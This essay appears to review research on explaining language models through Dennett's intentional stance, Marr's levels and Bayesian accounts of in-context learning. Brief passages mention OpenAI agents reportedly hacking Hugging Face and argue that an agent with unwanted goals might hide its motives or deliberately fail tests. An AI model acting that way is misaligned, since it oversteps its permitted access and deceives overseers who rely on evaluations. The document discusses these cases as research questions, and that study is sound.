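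Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), distinguishes a personal from a subpersonal level of explanation. At the personal level, a woman pulls her hand off a hot stove because it hurts, and there is nothing more to say at that level about how she knows that it hurts. At the subpersonal level, signals travel from her skin to her spinal cord and back to her muscles, and none of these parts is in pain. Beliefs and desires belong to the personal level, so people normally take the intentional stance towards a whole person, animal or machine. A theorist who describes a part as if it understood something is taking out one of Dennett's loans of intelligence.

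Interpretability researchers mostly describe parts of a network. For example, Anthropic found a path in Claude that computes the last digit of a sum. That is a good computational description of the path, and saying that the path wants to find the last digit would add nothing to it.

### Why the computation suits the environment

Bechtel and Shagrir, building on a 2010 paper by Shagrir, think a computational theory answers Marr's question of why by identifying a relation in the environment that the system preserves. Light often changes sharply at the edges of objects, so a system that finds the sharpest changes in brightness will often find edges. This is why the visual system takes derivatives rather than, for example, factorising numbers. The match is approximate, since a shadow can also cause a sharp change.

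People who take the intentional stance also use the environment, because they have to work out what a system in it would believe. But they can take the system's goal as given, as someone playing against a chess computer does.

The environment that matters most for a language model is the text it was trained on. A computational theory of the model should therefore explain how its behaviour reflects that text, including on tasks that don't look like predicting text.

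### Explanation and forecast

Marr's levels are meant to explain a system, whereas Dennett's stances are meant to predict its behaviour. Someone taking the intentional stance can expect an assistant to apologise for a mistake because it is polite, and usually be right, without knowing why it is polite. But a computational theory can also yield predictions, and where these differ from predictions made from the intentional stance, an experiment can show which are better.

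### Decoding ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind on the OpenAI language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that training a model to predict the next word from the words before it (autoregression) would affect its accuracy even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1, called rot-1, turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message says.

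A language model that decodes a message is looking for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

Only one message fits the code, so a model that knew the cipher perfectly could find the answer from *P*(input | output) alone. A real network estimates this probability imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the choice between them can depend on *P*(output), the probability of the output as ordinary text. Suppose a network's estimate of *P*(input | output) is 0.6 for the word "owl" and 0.1 for "own", but "own" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. The product of the two probabilities is then higher for "own", by 10 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues say that they are analysing the network at Marr's computational level, and they don't claim that it calculates these two quantities.

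They tested this by changing one word in each of 100 ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely word, then encoding the sentences in rot-13. Both models wrote the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "of their owl" to "of their own" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility".

The same effect appeared when whole sentences were improbable. The least probable sentences were made of shuffled words. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task than on common versions that were no simpler.

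| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is shuffled words | 28% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
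| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

The shift ciphers show how specific the effect is. Three shifts are common on the Internet: rot-1 because it is the simplest example, rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it, and rot-13 because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences correctly 82% of the time in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3, but only 2% in rot-2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others. Contrary to the theory, GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

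Someone taking the intentional stance would not have forecast these results. A person who can decode rot-1 and rot-3 understands the cipher and can also decode rot-2, so a rational agent who wants to answer correctly should get all three right. The forecaster could say that GPT-4 knows some shifts and not others, but Dennett thinks that listing exceptions like this turns the intentional stance into the design stance.

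A better repair is to treat GPT-4 as a rational agent who is unsure of the letters. A person reading smudged handwriting will also choose "own" over "owl", and will usually be right. This explains the direction of the errors, but not why the letters are harder to make out in rot-2 than in rot-3. To explain that, we need to know what was in the training text, which is part of Marr's "why" question.

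McCoy and colleagues predict that language models will find some tasks harder than others, not that the models can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, and they left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. What a network has learned need not match its training objective, but they used the objective only to form hypotheses, which they then tested on the trained networks.

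### What changed with reasoning models

A year later, many of the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 was much better overall but still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on the cipher task was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable.

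The gap between common and rare versions of tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on second letters.

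A rational agent would also spend longer on a harder problem, so in this respect o1 is easier to describe as an agent than GPT-4. But predicting which problems will be hard for o1 still requires knowing what is common in text. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to include every kind of training a system has had. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so these numbers are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

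### Giving a language model a goal

The best case for describing a language model as an agent is one where somebody has told it what to achieve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result within its capabilities − random result)

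Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's ability to measure blocks should let it reach 18 cm. If it actually reaches 16.5 cm, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

The researchers tested each model's skills separately to find out what it could do. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, and could take any number of measurements. The researchers then simulated how well it would build a tower with estimates of that quality. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did four such tasks in a simulated world with three to five blocks.

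Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

These results both support and limit the intentional stance. The models nearly always understood how to approach the task, so an observer who knew the goal could predict roughly what they would do. But an observer who assumed rationality would predict more measurements and better towers than the models produced. Dennett advises assuming perfect rationality and then revising downwards, and goal-directedness measures how much to revise. The revision carries over between tasks to some extent, because the models ranked in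 roughly the same order on all four. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, for how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the measure has predictive power across many kinds of task. They also tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal very well.

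*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose desires are fairly easy to guess. If we know a dog wants food, we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes there is food on the table. With a language model we are often unsure of both, so many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, find its way to a goal square through a simple maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model might have a goal of getting keys, or it might have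 a habit left over from training on text in which keys are useful. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine what happens inside a model as well as its behaviour.

### Inferring a belief

Researchers can forecast a model's answers more easily if they fix the goal and infer only the belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, representing a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

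They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision under a given rule, such as to act if the probability is above a third. The same rule can be stated as a bet that wins two points or loses one, or by saying that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A rational agent should act at the same degree of belief in all three versions.

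Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to forecast the rest. They scored the forecasts by how often they ranked outcomes in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for the most capable models were between 0.8 and 0.95. Forecasts for these models also remained accurate in an area, or with a wording of the rule, that they had not used to fit the method. Weaker models were much less predictable. When the question was put as a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability, an effect largely absent in the strongest model.

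This is stronger evidence for the intentional stance than the block-stacking results, because the researchers made forecasts and checked them. It shows that the models' answers are consistent with one another, which is only part of what Dennett's stance assumes. A forecaster who follows Dennett uses the system's situation to work out what it ought to believe, without first asking it a set of questions. A model could be consistently wrong about kidney disease and still do well on this test. Each question also involved a single decision about a yes-or-no matter, which is far simpler than a long task with tools.

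The experiment also bears on which system has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which passage the model had written. So the system to treat as an agent may be the weights together with the text so far, or a persona that the model adopts. Marr's computational level avoids this problem because one can state what the weights compute for any text.

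Investigators also use motives to explain behaviour after the event. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Zerilli's defence of intentional explanations

Explanations of this kind matter to people affected by a machine's decision, such as a prisoner refused parole because a network rated him high-risk. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether such a decision was justified, even if it leaves out how the network works.

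Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a person's job should normally meet the same standards, and that we accept a judge's reasons without examining the judge's brain. He also argues that brains and neural networks are similarly hard to understand. In 1977 Marr distinguished problems with a clean theory from those that depend on very many processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli puts human reasoning and neural networks in the second group, so he sees no reason to demand much deeper explanations from networks than from people.

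He also defends these explanations on their own merits, because they are short and let people predict what the system will do. If a council bans tall buildings, it is more useful to tell residents that the council wants to protect the parks and believes the ban will do so than to show them scans of the councillors' brains. Prediction also tests an explanation, because the reasons given for a decision should let us predict the same decision if the events happened again. So for Zerilli prediction and explanation are closely related, which narrows the last of the four differences.

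For Zerilli, the information about a prisoner and the generalisations learned in training play the role of beliefs in a network that rates prisoners, though he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. The network's desire is to assign a risk score, which he admits is somewhat trivial.

His clearest example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. He describes the network as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf can see that the network's decision was unjustified.

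The example is a good argument for short explanations, but not for the intentional stance. A person who takes that stance works out which beliefs the network ought to have, and the belief about snow is not one of them. Researchers found it by changing parts of the pictures and observing the results. "The network relies on snow" is as short as an explanation that mentions a belief, and it predicts just as well. Zerilli accepts that brief, accurate explanations can also be sufficient without mentioning beliefs and desires.

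The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that simplified explanations may not be faithful to what the system does. Zerilli replies that explanations can be idealised as long as they track the system's behaviour. He considers a network that scores prisoners using their age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and Zerilli thinks it would be valuable, though somewhat misleading. His view is reasonable for someone studying whether the system is unfair overall, but the explanation is less helpful to a prisoner who wants to appeal, because he needs to know which entries in his file to challenge.

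A more serious objection is that a system might hide its motives. Zerilli says that we can trust the reasons we ascribe to these systems because they aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive or ulterior motives. This is plausible for the networks he was writing about, which were trained to sort cases into categories, but much less safe for language models that act as agents. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers don't want might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves those goals. An explanation could then predict its behaviour accurately throughout testing and still be wrong about its motives. Zerilli does accept that people need to know how a system works when they want to control it or prevent malfunctions, and this often applies to language-model agents.

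## What does it mean to say that a transformer learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would?

A transformer learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would if its predictions match those that Bayes' rule gives for the mixture of tasks in its training data. This is in-context learning, so the predictions improve as the prompt supplies more examples, while the weights stay fixed and only the activations change. The claim is only about predictions, so a transformer could satisfy it without working through Bayes' rule step by step or having any beliefs.

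### Rational analysis

Claims of this kind come from rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson set out in his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*. The analyst describes the system's goal, its environment, and the limits on its computation, assuming as little as possible about those limits. The analyst then derives the best behaviour under these conditions and compares it with what the system does. If the two disagree, the analyst revises the description and tries again. The method can explain apparent defects such as forgetting. If people rarely need a fact that they haven't used for a year, and every stored fact makes searching slower, then the best memory would lose track of old facts.

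Rational analysis is close to Marr's computational level, since both explain behaviour by the task and the environment. But Anderson included the system's limits when working out the best answer, whereas Marr left them to his two lower levels. Like Dennett's intentional stance, rational analysis assumes the system does roughly what it ought to do, but it ascribes no beliefs or desires. For example, the account of forgetting doesn't require anyone to believe that old facts are useless.

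Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply the method to neural networks. The goal is the training objective, the environment is the training data, and the limits come from the architecture and the training procedure. They mainly analyze the learning process, and describe the trained network only as the product of that process.

### Three heads in four tosses

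Training a network to predict the next item across many tasks pushes its forecasts towards the posterior predictive for those tasks. This is the Bayesian forecast of the next observation, an average of the forecasts under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability given the data.

Suppose researchers train a network on sequences of five coin tosses. For each sequence, a program picks a new coin. Its bias, the probability that it lands heads, can be anything from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The network receives the tosses but never the bias. Out of 60,000 such sequences, about 3,000 begin with heads, heads, tails, heads, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The network has to give the same probability of heads, *q*, for all 3,000, because its input is identical in each case. Its average error on them is

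−(2/3) log *q* − (1/3) log(1 − *q*)

The expected log loss is 0.693 if the forecast *q* is 0.5, and 0.654 if *q* is 0.75, the share of heads so far. It is lowest, at 0.637, when *q* is 2/3, so training pushes the forecast towards 2/3.

Now suppose that half the training coins have a bias of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Out of 60,000 sequences, about 3,264 begin with the same four tosses, and about 2,496 of those continue with heads, so the best forecast for the same prompt becomes 0.76.

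Bayes' rule gives the same numbers without counting any sequences. A coin with bias 0.8 produces those four tosses with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, and a coin with bias 0.2 produces them with probability 0.0064. The 0.8 coin is therefore 16 times as likely, so its probability is 16/17. The forecast is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.76. When every bias is equally likely beforehand, averaging over all of them gives (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 4/6.

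The two methods agree because both give the probability of heads after those four tosses, under the process that generated the training data. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues prove this for tasks in general. They show that a network's average training error equals the average of the formula above, with the posterior predictive in place of 2/3 and 1/3, so the error is lowest when the network's forecast is the posterior predictive.

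| Coins in training | Best forecast after 3 heads in 4 tosses | Best forecast after 60 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally often | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Bias 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Fair coins only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As with GPT-4 and the shift ciphers, a forecaster who takes the intentional stance needs to know what was in the training data. Without knowing this, most people would think of ordinary coins, which are nearly all fair, and say that the network ought to expect heads about half the time. That prediction is right only for the network in the last row.

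The derivation shows which forecasts have the lowest error, but a real network may not produce them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for it to do so. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian forecasts, and training must reach that setting. The derivation also doesn't cover prompts that can't occur in training. For example, if every training coin had two heads or two tails, no training sequence would contain both heads and tails. A prompt with both would have no Bayesian forecast, and training would never have corrected the network's answer to it.

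### Early versions of the argument

In 2019, before large language models made in-context learning well known, Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a Bayesian account of networks that adapt to new tasks. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, they argued that networks trained on many tasks behave as if they had a probabilistic model of those tasks and come close to the best possible forecasts.

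Müller and colleagues used the result to build a practical forecasting method. Exact Bayesian forecasts are often too hard to calculate, but it is usually easy to write a program that generates examples of the tasks. They trained transformers on such examples and then used them to make Bayesian forecasts for new data. They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves and one of the few cases where the exact forecast is easy to calculate. Given some points on an unknown curve, the transformer's forecasts and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact solution, the transformer came closer to the correct forecasts than two standard approximations, and it was more than 200 times as fast.

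*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match between a transformer and an exact Bayesian method on another statistical problem. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the paper selects cases where the exact method itself makes fairly large errors and judges the match relative to those errors.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to language models. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". They suggest that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which makes its later parts more predictable from its earlier parts. A model has to infer the concept to predict such documents well, and it can infer one from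 a prompt in the same way.

A prompt like this is unusual because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the most probable continuation is still the right one, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, four tosses with three heads make the 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as the other, and eight tosses with six heads make it 256 times as likely. Longer prompts similarly make the wrong concepts less likely. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and that the prompt's concept occurs in that text.

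Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more or longer examples in the prompt. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a transformer with 4 layers was right 60% of the time and one with 16 layers 85% of the time. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, and when the prompts came from concepts that were not in training. The last row of the coin table explains the first failure. If all the training coins are the same, there is nothing to infer from the tosses, so the best forecast never changes.

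Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples often changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the Bayesian account less well. The examples are independent, so their order carries no information about the concept. A perfect forecaster for the training documents might be somewhat sensitive to order, because order matters within a document, but Xie and colleagues leave open whether that explains an effect this large.

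### How many tasks are enough?

Training data contain a finite number of tasks, so the forecasts with the lowest training error can be poor on new tasks. In the coin table, a network trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins should still forecast 0.80 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, because the 0.8 coin is the only plausible source among those two.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what happens as the number of training tasks grows. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, like the unit prices of eight goods. Each example in the prompt gives eight quantities and the total bill, with some random noise added to the total. Prices and quantities can be negative. The prompt has up to 16 examples, and the network has to predict each total. They drew a fixed number of price lists from a bell-shaped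 distribution, trained a transformer on those lists only, and tested it on both those lists and new ones.

They compared the network with two ideal forecasts. The memorising forecast averages the training lists, weighted by how well each fits the bills so far, and has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The generalising forecast allows for any price list from the original distribution and is the best forecast for new tasks. It amounts to ridge regression, which fits prices to the bills while pulling the estimated prices towards zero.

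With up to 64 training lists, the network's error closely tracked that of the memorising forecast, so it did well on the training lists and badly on new ones. With more lists, the network moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, extra training on the same lists made the network rely on them more, as one would expect. Above the threshold, extra training brought it closer to ridge regression instead. Lack of practice on the training lists doesn't explain this, since with 32,768 lists the standard training run included about 3,900 sequences for each one.

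The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, and weight decay also lowered it. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of goods, to about 65,000 lists for 32 goods, although the space of possible price lists grows much faster.

Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian with respect to its training tasks. The memorising forecast would have had a lower training error, but the network learned something close to ridge regression, which is less accurate on the training lists and much better on new ones. The coin derivation therefore doesn't predict this network's forecasts, because training did not reach the forecasts with the lowest training error. To check whether the network had just stored its lists imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorising forecast by the amount that helped it most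 on new tasks, and the network still did better.

### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the network gives up accuracy for simplicity. The memorising forecast needs a table of every training task, while the generalising forecast is a short formula however many tasks there are. They treat training as Bayesian inference too, with the two forecasts as competing hypotheses. After *N* steps of training, the log odds in favour of memorising are

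γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>(*L*<sub>G</sub> − *L*<sub>M</sub>) − log 2 · (*K*<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − *K*<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

M and G stand for memorising and generalising. *L* is a forecast's average error on the training tasks, so the first part of the formula measures how much better memorising fits the data. It grows with the number of training steps, but less than proportionally. *K* is the length of the shortest program that can produce the forecast, including any tables it needs, so the second part penalises complexity. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and tables with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result. They chose the constants α, β and γ to fit the networks' behaviour.

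The formula predicts that a network's output will be a mixture of the two forecasts. In the coin example, the memorising forecast is 0.76 and the generalising forecast is 0.67. Log odds of −2 put a weight of 12% on memorising, which gives an output of 0.68. Log odds of 0 give 0.72, and log odds of 2 give 0.75.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on small transformers with three kinds of task. One was regression like that of Raventós and colleagues, and another was classification. In the third, a task is an urn containing, for example, eight types of ball in fixed proportions, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. This is the coin example with more sides, and the generalising forecast for a type of ball is (times drawn + 1)/(total draws + number of types). (Their appendix leaves the number of types out of the denominator, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.)

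They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks. The formula also predicted the remaining combinations well. Averaged across 72 such sets of experiments, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 for classification. This is strong evidence, because there are only three constants for each set of 11 training runs and the method does not use the networks' weights.

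The formula also explains why some networks generalise for a while and then stop. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network behaves like the generalising forecast. Later, the better fit of the memorising forecast outweighs the penalty. With few tasks, the table is small and the network switches to memorising almost at once. With many tasks, the switch comes so late that training usually ends first. The formula predicts that the time of the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments with urns matched this prediction. For 256 and 512 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps to see the switch, which came later than the formula predicted.

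The networks that learned to add modulo 113 did the opposite, memorising first and generalising later. The formula doesn't predict this. It would favour the rotation method from the start, because a memorised table of sums is more complex and no more accurate on the training pairs. The formula leaves out how quickly training can find each method, which probably also affects which one a network learns first.

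Wurgaft and colleagues list other limitations. The formula applies only after some initial training, and they tested its predictions only on tasks from the training set. It assumes only two candidate forecasts. The compressed size of a program may also be a poor guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification experiments, they had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. An analyst who can adjust a system's assumed limits after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the results that needed no adjustment are more convincing.

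### Bayesian under which assumptions?

Raventós and colleagues call a network non-Bayesian when it generalises and has a higher training error as a result. Wurgaft and colleagues call the same behaviour approximately Bayesian, assuming slow learning from data and a preference for simple solutions. The two groups differ mostly in what they include in the prior. Raventós and colleagues use the list of training tasks as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues add a prior over the forecasts that training can produce, and argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

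That is reasonable, but one can find a prior to fit a great many forecasts, so calling a network Bayesian explains little unless something independent fixes the prior. In the coin example, the training coins fix it. Wurgaft and colleagues' prior also depends on a constant that they fitted to the networks, but it is justified by how well it predicts the behavior of networks they had not used for fitting.

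Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what would happen with unlimited training. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for up to 2 million steps, and those above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues object that this measures the distance to only one of the two forecasts. Their regression networks moved towards both, but faster towards memorising, so they think a switch to memorising is likely in the end. Their examples had 256 and 512 training tasks, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in their own networks. Raventós and colleagues also saw networks below that threshold turn back towards memorising, so it is still uncertain whether a network above it would ever switch. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows for a network that never does, because with enough tasks the two forecasts become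 nearly identical and memorising has almost no advantage.

Whichever prior is right, a match between a network's forecasts and Bayesian ones is a finding at Marr's computational level. A network that forecasts 0.67 after three heads in four tosses might weigh many possible biases of the coin, or it might count the heads, add one and divide by six.

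## Do transformers behave as the Bayesian account predicts, and by what algorithm?

Small transformers trained on artificial data usually forecast almost exactly as the Bayesian account predicts. Large language models do so only roughly, and some of their forecasts are inconsistent in a way that rules out exact Bayesian forecasting, even for repeated tosses of one coin. Neither finding shows which algorithm the networks use, because several algorithms give the same forecasts on many prompts.

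### Forecasting the toss after next

A Bayesian who knows that all the tosses come from one coin gives the next toss and the one after it the same probability of heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, then after three heads in four tosses the probability of heads on the fifth is 2/3. Suppose the Bayesian makes up the fifth toss instead of observing it, choosing heads with probability 2/3. The forecast for the sixth toss is then 5/7 if the made-up toss is heads and 4/7 if it is tails. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Making up data adds no information, so on average it leaves the forecast unchanged.

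Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this consistency, which statisticians call the martingale property. They show that a system without it can't be doing Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If filling in the missing results shifts the average forecast, the company may stop the trial because of a change that didn't come from real patient data.

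Falck and colleagues had six models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continue each sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian model. When the models saw 50 coin tosses and continued for 25 more, most stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when the models continued for 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

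The shorter continuations are better evidence, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each toss has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 tosses. After 50 tosses, reasonable priors for the coin's bias give almost the same results.

But the test assumes that a Bayesian would treat the order as irrelevant. Ordinary text contains many sequences with trends, such as prices and temperatures, so a Bayesian forecaster trained on text might give some weight to a trend when forecasting later items. Falck and colleagues' results therefore rule out a Bayesian who is sure that the source is fixed, but not one with more complicated assumptions. That second possibility is hard to test unless someone says what the assumptions are.

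### Older tosses count for less

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach the more favourable conclusion that language models start from poor priors but update them in a broadly Bayesian way. All the models they tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling models without assistant training how often the coin landed heads had little effect, and they usually still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them tosses worked better. Three tosses helped significantly, although even 100 did not bring the forecasts all the way to the true bias.

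However, the rule that best fitted their models gives older tosses less weight, unlike the Bayesian rule for a fixed coin. They showed the models 100 tosses, with a bias of 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. The best-fitting rule multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new toss. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a starting count of one for each side, the forecast is 0.67 after heads-heads-tails-heads and 0.65 after heads-heads-heads-tails. The Bayesian rule for a fixed coin gives 0.67 for both.

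A forecaster that discounts old tosses like this would still pass the test with made-up tosses, because its average forecast doesn't change. But the order of the tosses affects its answer, so it isn't Bayesian about a fixed coin. The martingale property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for being Bayesian in this sense. Discounting makes sense if the coin might change, as it did in this experiment.

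Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test and that reordering the same examples changes their forecasts. They argue that what matters is how much error these failures add, measured in bits. A forecast of 0.5 for the outcome that occurs has an error of one bit. After 256 tosses, two Qwen2.5 models (with 7 and 14 billion weights) had 0.020 and 0.011 bits more error per forecast than the Bayesian forecast.

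These losses are less negligible than they look, since forecasting 0.67 when the Bayesian forecast is 0.75 adds only about 0.02 bits of loss. The test also can't distinguish a Bayesian from somebody who reports the share of heads. If 192 of the 256 tosses are heads, the share is 0.750 and the Bayesian forecast is 0.748. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw share, especially after few examples. But the raw share is a weak baseline, because after a single head it gives tails a probability of zero.

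*BayesBench* (2026) gave language models 100 tosses, one at a time, in a conversation. Their forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was far from both.

### Small transformers and exact answers

Researchers can run stricter tests when they generate the training data themselves, because they can then calculate the exact Bayesian forecast. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) describes one small transformer trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another trained on coins with every bias equally likely. Both were tested on new sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian forecasters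 was 2.290 bits.

They also used 64 tokens that work like the squares of a chessboard. A piece jumps from square to square. Its next column depends only on its present column, and its next row only on its present row. Each sequence has its own probabilities for these jumps, but each token stands for the same square throughout training. The network can therefore learn the probabilities for columns and rows separately, which takes far fewer tokens than learning them for all 64 squares.

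Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the labels without retraining the network. Somebody watching a long sequence might notice that the old columns and rows were no longer independent, and start learning square by square. A Bayesian forecaster limited to the training sources can't do this, because all its hypotheses treat columns and rows as independent, so it should keep making large errors however long the sequence is. In one setting, after 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian forecaster was losing 2.299 bits per token compared with a forecaster that used the true probabilities, and the transformer was losing 2.309. Someone who took the intentional stance and expected the network to learn from its mistakes would have been wrong.

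In another test, the jump probabilities changed after 256 tokens. The Bayesian account predicts that changing both columns and rows adds twice as much error as changing only one, or 0.345 bits after 1,024 tokens. The transformer's extra error was 0.350 bits. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, since Feder and Urbanke point out that any forecaster that treats columns and rows separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

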